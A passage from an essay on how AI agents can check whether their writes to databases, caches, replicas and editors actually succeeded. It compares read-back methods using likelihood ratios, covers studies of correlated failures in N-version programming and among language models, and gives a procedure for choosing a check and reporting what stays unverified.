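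- A lagging read goes to a replica. It misses 10% of successful writes and every failed one. A miss has a ratio of 0.1/1, or 0.1, and raises the chance of failure to 17%. An agent that treated every miss as a failure would be wrong five times out of six.

The table applies the same rates to 10,000 writes, of which 200 fail.

| Read | Result | Failed writes | Successful writes | Chance that the write failed |
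|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-path | New value | 190 | 9,800 | 1.9% |
| Same-path | Missing | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Independent | New value | 10 | 9,604 | 0.1% |
| Independent | Missing | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| Lagging | New value | 0 | 8,820 | 0% |
| Lagging | Missing | 200 | 980 | 17% |

A miss on the same path proves that the write failed, but it happens after only 10 of the 200 failures. A lagging read that finds the value proves that the write succeeded. Even with the independent read, the odds that the write failed are only about even after a miss, so the agent should read again before it repeats the write.

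Developers rarely know how their own check behaves when a write fails. Normal operation shows how often the read finds the value after a successful write, but a check that has passed 10,000 times may still be unable to fail. A developer can test this by making writes fail on purpose in a test system, for instance by closing the connection before the commit, and counting how often the read still shows the new value. If it never does in 60 failed writes, the developer can be 95% confident that the check misses fewer than 5% of failures, but only for the kind of failure tested.

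### The cases side by side

| Case | What the write and the read share | Typical error | What ends the error | A read that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File printed after a failed write to disk | The operating system's page cache | False confirmation | The page leaves memory or the machine restarts | A direct read from the disk |
| Row read before the commit | The open transaction | False confirmation | A rollback or a lost connection | A read of committed data on another connection |
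| Row read after an asynchronous commit | The server's memory | False confirmation | A crash | No query of the row, but the log's position on disk would show it |
| Row read on a primary that then fails | The primary | False confirmation | A failover | A read from a replica |
| Row read on a slow replica | Nothing, since the read reaches an older copy | False alarm | The replica catches up | A read from the primary, or one with a freshness token |
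| Permission check after a removal | Nothing, since the answer comes from an older snapshot | False alarm | A newer snapshot | A fully consistent check |
| Post that a client library puts back | The client's own list of posts | False confirmation | Enough newer posts | A read without the library |
| Agent memory after an update that failed late | The graph and vector stores | False confirmation | A rebuild from the old master record | A read of the master record |
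| Edit in an open file | The editor's buffer | False confirmation | Closing the file without saving | A read in the terminal |
| Price on an optimistic page | The page's memory | False confirmation | The server's refusal or a reload | A query to the server |
| Price changed while offline | The device's local store | False confirmation | The server's refusal or the loss of the device | A query to the server |

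Waiting helps in only some of the cases. It resolves both false alarms in the table, provided that the replica is still receiving changes and the permission system keeps moving to newer snapshots. It also works on the price page once the refusal arrives. It may not help with an editor, which can hold unsaved text for days, or with a transaction, which can stay open until something closes it.

Other errors become visible only after a crash, after a failover or, in the failed disk writes that Rebello and colleagues tested, after the page has left memory. Until then, every ordinary reader may get the new value.

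Sometimes no read can detect the problem in time. In Li's proof, a delayed request looks the same as a lost one, so every read has a likelihood ratio of 1 until the delayed request's effect becomes visible.

A read can also be right when the agent makes it but wrong soon afterwards. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the data is right once all attempts have stopped and whether an older attempt can still make it wrong after the tool has reported completion. For example, if a browser click starts a timer in the page, the normal reply to the click doesn't show that the page has stored anything or that the timer's work is over.

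### Why a second opinion may add little

In a *common-mode failure*, one cause defeats several components that are meant to back each other up. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. A shared cache can likewise defeat both a write and the read-back meant to check it.

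Their experiment, published in 1986, tested this problem in software. N-version programming runs several programs written separately from the same specification and uses the majority's answer. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one input in a million. Some engineers had also proposed testing programs by treating an output as correct whenever two of them produced it. An agent reasons in much the same way when it assumes its write was stored because the value it read back matches the value it wrote.

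Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

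Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The programs shared no code, but their programmers had made similar mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

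Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They rejected only the assumption behind the predicted reliability of N-version programming, not the technique itself. Some proponents of the technique still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), and their results support the original finding. They gave the same specification to five agent systems, which used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. In a million test cases, there were 429 on which two or more of these programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the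 same geometric mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still helped, because it removes mistakes that only one program in the group makes. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one very poor program with 10,469 failures, which any two better programs can outvote. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that most of the group share, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

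The pattern also appears in shorter programming tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

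#### Asking another model

Models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

A second model can still be a useful reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 43% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised this to 57%. Two reviews by the other model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer. Reviewing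 again in the same session scored lowest of the ten methods tested. These comparisons are less certain because Song couldn't check the records of the same-model reviews against the original output.

But Song's reviewers could see the errors. A model that examines an address fetched from a cache can't see whether the database stored it, because the text is the same either way. Its verdict on whether the address was stored has a likelihood ratio of 1, however capable the model is and whoever trained it. A second model is still worth using because it may notice that the first misread a digit or opened the wrong customer's record.

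Repeating the call has the same limitation. Suppose the agent makes two reads like the independent one in the example, each of which wrongly shows the new value after 5% of failed writes. If the reads go wrong for unrelated reasons, both are wrong after 0.25% of failed writes, and seeing the new value twice lowers the chance that the write failed to about 0.005%. If one cache behind both reads causes all the wrong results, the chance stays at about 0.1%.

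### If most writes succeed anyway

The fact that most writes succeed can justify skipping the check, but it doesn't make a weak check sufficient. In the example, an agent that never checks is right 98% of the time, which may be good enough for a draft or a private note. The same-path read raises that only to 98.1%, and the agent may then report the write as verified.

Small risks also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent makes fifty writes whose failures are unrelated, and every read-back shows the new value. The chance that all fifty succeeded is 36% without a check, 38% with the same-path read and 95% with the independent read.

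Failures also aren't spread evenly in practice. The Memgraph program that never committed lost all of its first 1,262 updates, so the usual success rate of database writes didn't apply to it. During an outage in which half of all writes fail, there is still a 49% chance that a write failed after a read on the same path returns the value, compared with 5% after the independent read returns it.

Whether the independent read is worth its price depends on how much an undetected failure costs. If each one costs the shop €50, the same-path read saves €500 over 10,000 writes by catching 10 failures, and the independent read saves €9,500 by catching 190. The independent read also produces 386 misses that someone has to investigate, 196 of them false alarms. At €1 each, the investigations cost €386, a small part of the saving. If a lost write costs only a few cents, the investigations would cost more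 than the read saves.

### What a same-path read still catches

A same-path read can catch a wrong value or a change to the wrong record, so it is more informative in the many tasks where these mistakes are more common than lost writes. The 95% in the example assumes that nearly all failures are losses the read can't see. If 100 of the 200 failures were instead wrong values or changes to the wrong record, and the read caught all 100, seeing the right value would lower the chance of failure from 2% to about 1%.

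The agent has to compare the result with the customer's original request. If it misread the postcode in her email, the database will return the same wrong postcode the agent sent, and the two will match. The write and the check then share the agent's mistake, just as they can share a cache.

The read also has to cover enough of the data to reveal unintended changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a test in ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools, in which a run created an unrequested reminder and still passed all 12 checks of the task's goal. Comparing all the observed changes with the approved ones exposed the reminder. The comparison took about 3 milliseconds for 500 changes.

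Searching for a single email has a similar gap. In one of Li's tests, the network delivered a request twice while the agent received an ordinary success response. The six strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of these runs. A search that checks only whether the email exists would succeed in every such case. Counting the emails would reveal the duplicate, but too late to prevent it.

A quick same-path read is therefore a good early check, provided that the agent doesn't rely on it for more than it can show. Saltzer and colleagues suggested something similar for their file transfer. Before the final comparison, the receiving program could send back a checksum of the part received so far, so the sender could resend only the damaged part.

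### When an independent read is slow or unavailable

Independent reads can take a lot of computing resources, and AuthZed advises developers to use fully consistent permission checks sparingly. But a read needs to be independent only of the component likely to hide the failure. If the risk is a stale snapshot, a check with a freshness token is enough and takes fewer resources.

An agent can also check many writes with only a few reads. If it enters 1,000 orders with a new tool, it can look up the first one on a separate connection before continuing, which will usually reveal a missing commit. That lookup won't find twenty orders lost at random, so at the end the agent can fetch all 1,000 orders with one query on the separate connection and compare them with the original list.

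Choosing a better read can't eliminate every delay. In Li's test with delays of up to two hours, even an ideal wrapper, given each request's finish time in advance, averaged 19.5 simulated minutes per run, compared with about three for agents without a wrapper. In such a system, attaching an idempotency key to the first request is more useful than a more elaborate check.

A same-path read is no stronger as evidence when it is the only read available. In that case, the agent can ask someone who has independent access, or finish the task and say what it couldn't check.

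### A procedure for choosing the check

1. Name the claim. "The order is saved" can mean that the database has committed it, that it would survive the loss of a server, or that the warehouse can see it. If the task asks for exactly one invoice, the claim includes the number.
2. List what the read shares with the write, such as the connection, transaction, cache, server, browser or editor, and the agent's own idea of the right value. The agent can't see most of these, so the tool's developer should put them in its description.
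3. Choose the cheapest read that excludes the likely failure. For each candidate, ask what it would return if the write had failed in that way. If the answer is "the new value", the read can't test for that failure. If no read passes, use other evidence, such as the result of the first fsync.
4. Report what the check established and list the rest as unverified.

Suppose the agent enters order 5127 for a lamp and needs to check that the warehouse can see it. The warehouse's software reads from a replica, so the likely failures are a missing commit and a replica that is behind. Reading the row inside the transaction before the commit would succeed even if the commit never happened, and reading it from the primary afterwards wouldn't show whether the replica had caught up.

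The agent's tool therefore commits the order, records the log position, waits for the warehouse's replica to reach it, and reads the order there on the same connection. The read should return the lamp and the address from the customer's email. If the wait times out, the agent still doesn't know whether the warehouse can see the order, but it has no reason to enter the order again.

After a successful read, the agent could report: "Order 5127 is committed, and the warehouse's database returns it with the correct item and address. I haven't verified that the warehouse's software has retrieved it."
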